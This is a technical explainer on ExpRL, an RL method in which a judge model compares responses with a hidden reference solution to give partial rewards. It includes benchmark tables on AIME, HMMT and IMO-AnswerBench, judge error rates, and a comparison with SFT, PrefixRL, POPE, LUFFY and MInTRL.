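In ExpRL, Xiang and colleagues give a human-written reference solution to a judge but never show any of it to the model being trained. The judge compares the model's response with the reference and assigns a score from 1 to 5. They convert a score of g into a reward of (g − 1)/4, which ranges from 0 to 1. A response that finds the right approach but makes a late mistake can therefore receive a higher reward than one that makes no progress. They train the model by RL on these partial rewards to prepare it for ordinary RL with right-or-wrong rewards.

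ExpRL-Outcome scores the complete response. ExpRL-Process scores the text up to the end of each segment, using the headings that the model puts between its steps as boundaries. If s₁ to s_T are the converted scores after each of the T segments, the advantages are

A₁ = s₁ − s_T
Aₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁ for later segments

Suppose the judge gives scores of 2, 3, 5 and 4, which become 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The advantages are −0.5, +0.25, +0.5 and −0.25. Training reinforces the second and third segments, which made progress, and discourages the fourth, which lost some of that progress.

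The first segment's advantage is negative whenever the response later improves on it, so a sound opening can receive a penalty because good work followed. The advantages of all segments in a response add up to zero, so they reward progress within a response but do not directly favour the better of two responses. A response with only one segment therefore gets an advantage of exactly zero, and many responses had one heading or none by the end of training. Xiang and colleagues attribute the disappearance of headings mainly to a penalty for exceeding the length limit. Two other ways of computing the advantages gave similar results.

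### Results of ExpRL

Xiang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts, with a copy of the model as the judge. Their baselines included SFT on the reference solutions, GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, and self-distillation, a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is shown the reference solution and acts as the teacher. They then trained every version with GRPO for 500 more steps. The first table gives pass@1 before and after those steps.

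| Preparation | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 46.5% | 51.4% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | 6.0% → 26.6% | 5.7% → 30.3% | 3.4% → 20.1% | 4.2% → 21.8% |
| GRPO | 48.7% → 56.0% | 51.4% → 58.8% | 41.7% → 42.9% | 34.4% → 35.3% |
| Self-distillation | 43.0% → 55.6% | 53.9% → 58.4% | 39.9% → 46.1% | 30.5% → 35.2% |
| ExpRL-Outcome | 50.5% → 59.1% | 57.5% → 61.7% | 44.2% → 49.1% | 33.6% → 37.9% |
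| ExpRL-Process | 51.8% → 58.1% | 57.5% → 63.4% | 45.2% → 48.1% | 32.0% → 35.7% |

The second table gives pass@16 after preparation, before the final RL stage.

| Preparation | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 72.3% | 80.3% | 68.4% | 52.7% |
| SFT on human solutions | 31.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| GRPO | 76.4% | 77.6% | 67.6% | 54.6% |
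| Self-distillation | 71.4% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 52.6% |
| ExpRL-Outcome | 77.3% | 81.0% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| ExpRL-Process | 74.3% | 81.1% | 71.5% | 54.3% |

After the final RL stage, both versions of ExpRL beat every baseline on all four tests. The margins over GRPO are moderate. On AIME 2026, the better version leads GRPO by 4.7 points, or about one and a half of the 30 problems. The evidence for wider coverage is weaker still, since pass@16 on AIME 2026 rose by less than a point over the starting model. Coverage improved more clearly on the training problems. ExpRL-Process solved more of them at least once than GRPO did, and reached those first correct answers sooner.

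ExpRL's SFT baseline trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human-written solutions. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2025 fell from 46.5% to 6.0%, and RL restored only part of the loss. This is little evidence about imitating reasoning traces, because human-written solutions leave out most of the trial and error in a model's reasoning, and the model already reasoned well in its own style. The result does support DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns of reasoning can limit a model. A fairer test of ExpRL against SFT would use correct traces from a reasoning model, as most current recipes do.

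### Where a reference solution stops helping

The judge's accuracy depends on the reference. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a high score to a wrong response and how often it gave a low score to a right one, then averaged the two rates. On mathematics, a 4B-parameter judge had an average error rate of 17.8% with the correct reference, 39.2% with no reference and 50.4% with a reference for a different problem. A 0.6B judge did little better than chance even with the correct reference. Still, a 4B judge improved an 8B model, so the judge can be smaller than the model being trained.

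That 8B experiment mixed mathematics, science and programming, and measured scores after preparation only. ExpRL-Outcome had the best average in mathematics (31.0%, versus 24.9% for GRPO) and a small lead in science. In programming, it raised pass@1 from 36.5% to 41.9%, but GRPO reached 55.0%.

Programming differs because running the tests already gives a reliable reward, and a correct program can look nothing like the reference. Partial progress is also hard to judge, since a half-finished program may not run at all. The reference did not help the judge on programming tasks, where its error rate was 9.7% with the correct reference and 8.2% without one. For code with good tests, a developer should probably use the tests directly.

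### What each approach needs

| Approach | Outside material | Use during training | Main extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | complete traces | target to imitate | traces close enough to the model's own style |
| PrefixRL | one correct trace per problem | first part goes into the prompt | sampling until a success, or another model's traces |
| POPE | human or other outside solutions | short prefix goes into the prompt | a model that can follow partial solutions |
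| LUFFY | complete traces from a stronger model | one weighted example in each group | changes to the RL loss |
| MInTRL | short corrections | inserted into rollouts | a judge that runs during sampling |
| ExpRL | reference solutions | seen only by the judge | a judge call for every response or segment |

No study compares all of these methods on the same model and problems. PrefixRL, POPE and ExpRL share an author, Amrith Setlur, so their similar conclusions about the weaknesses of SFT are not fully independent.

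The choice of method depends first on what data and models a developer has. POPE and ExpRL suit a collection of human solutions, since SFT on those solutions can seriously damage the model. PrefixRL suits correct traces from an earlier model, and it needs little more than a change to the prompts and a mask on the borrowed tokens. A model available only through an API can supply text for use as starting points or grading guides, and MInTRL does not require that model's token probabilities. But MInTRL and ExpRL keep a second model running throughout the guided part of training, and the compute this takes grows with the number and length of the rollouts.

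SFT is the simplest option. It uses standard tools, trains on each trace without generating any text, and produces a checkpoint from which many RL runs can start. It can also teach things that a prefix or a score may not, such as the answer format in the advertising task that Sun and colleagues built. In that task, a judge of partial progress could have rewarded better investigations while leaving many answers unreadable.

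Some models, such as R1-Zero, do not need this help. The guided methods are largely untested on models that cannot yet reason at length, since PrefixRL, POPE and ExpRL all started from models with considerable training in step-by-step reasoning. That training had supplied the basic habits, and prefixes or graded attempts helped with the problems the models still could not solve.
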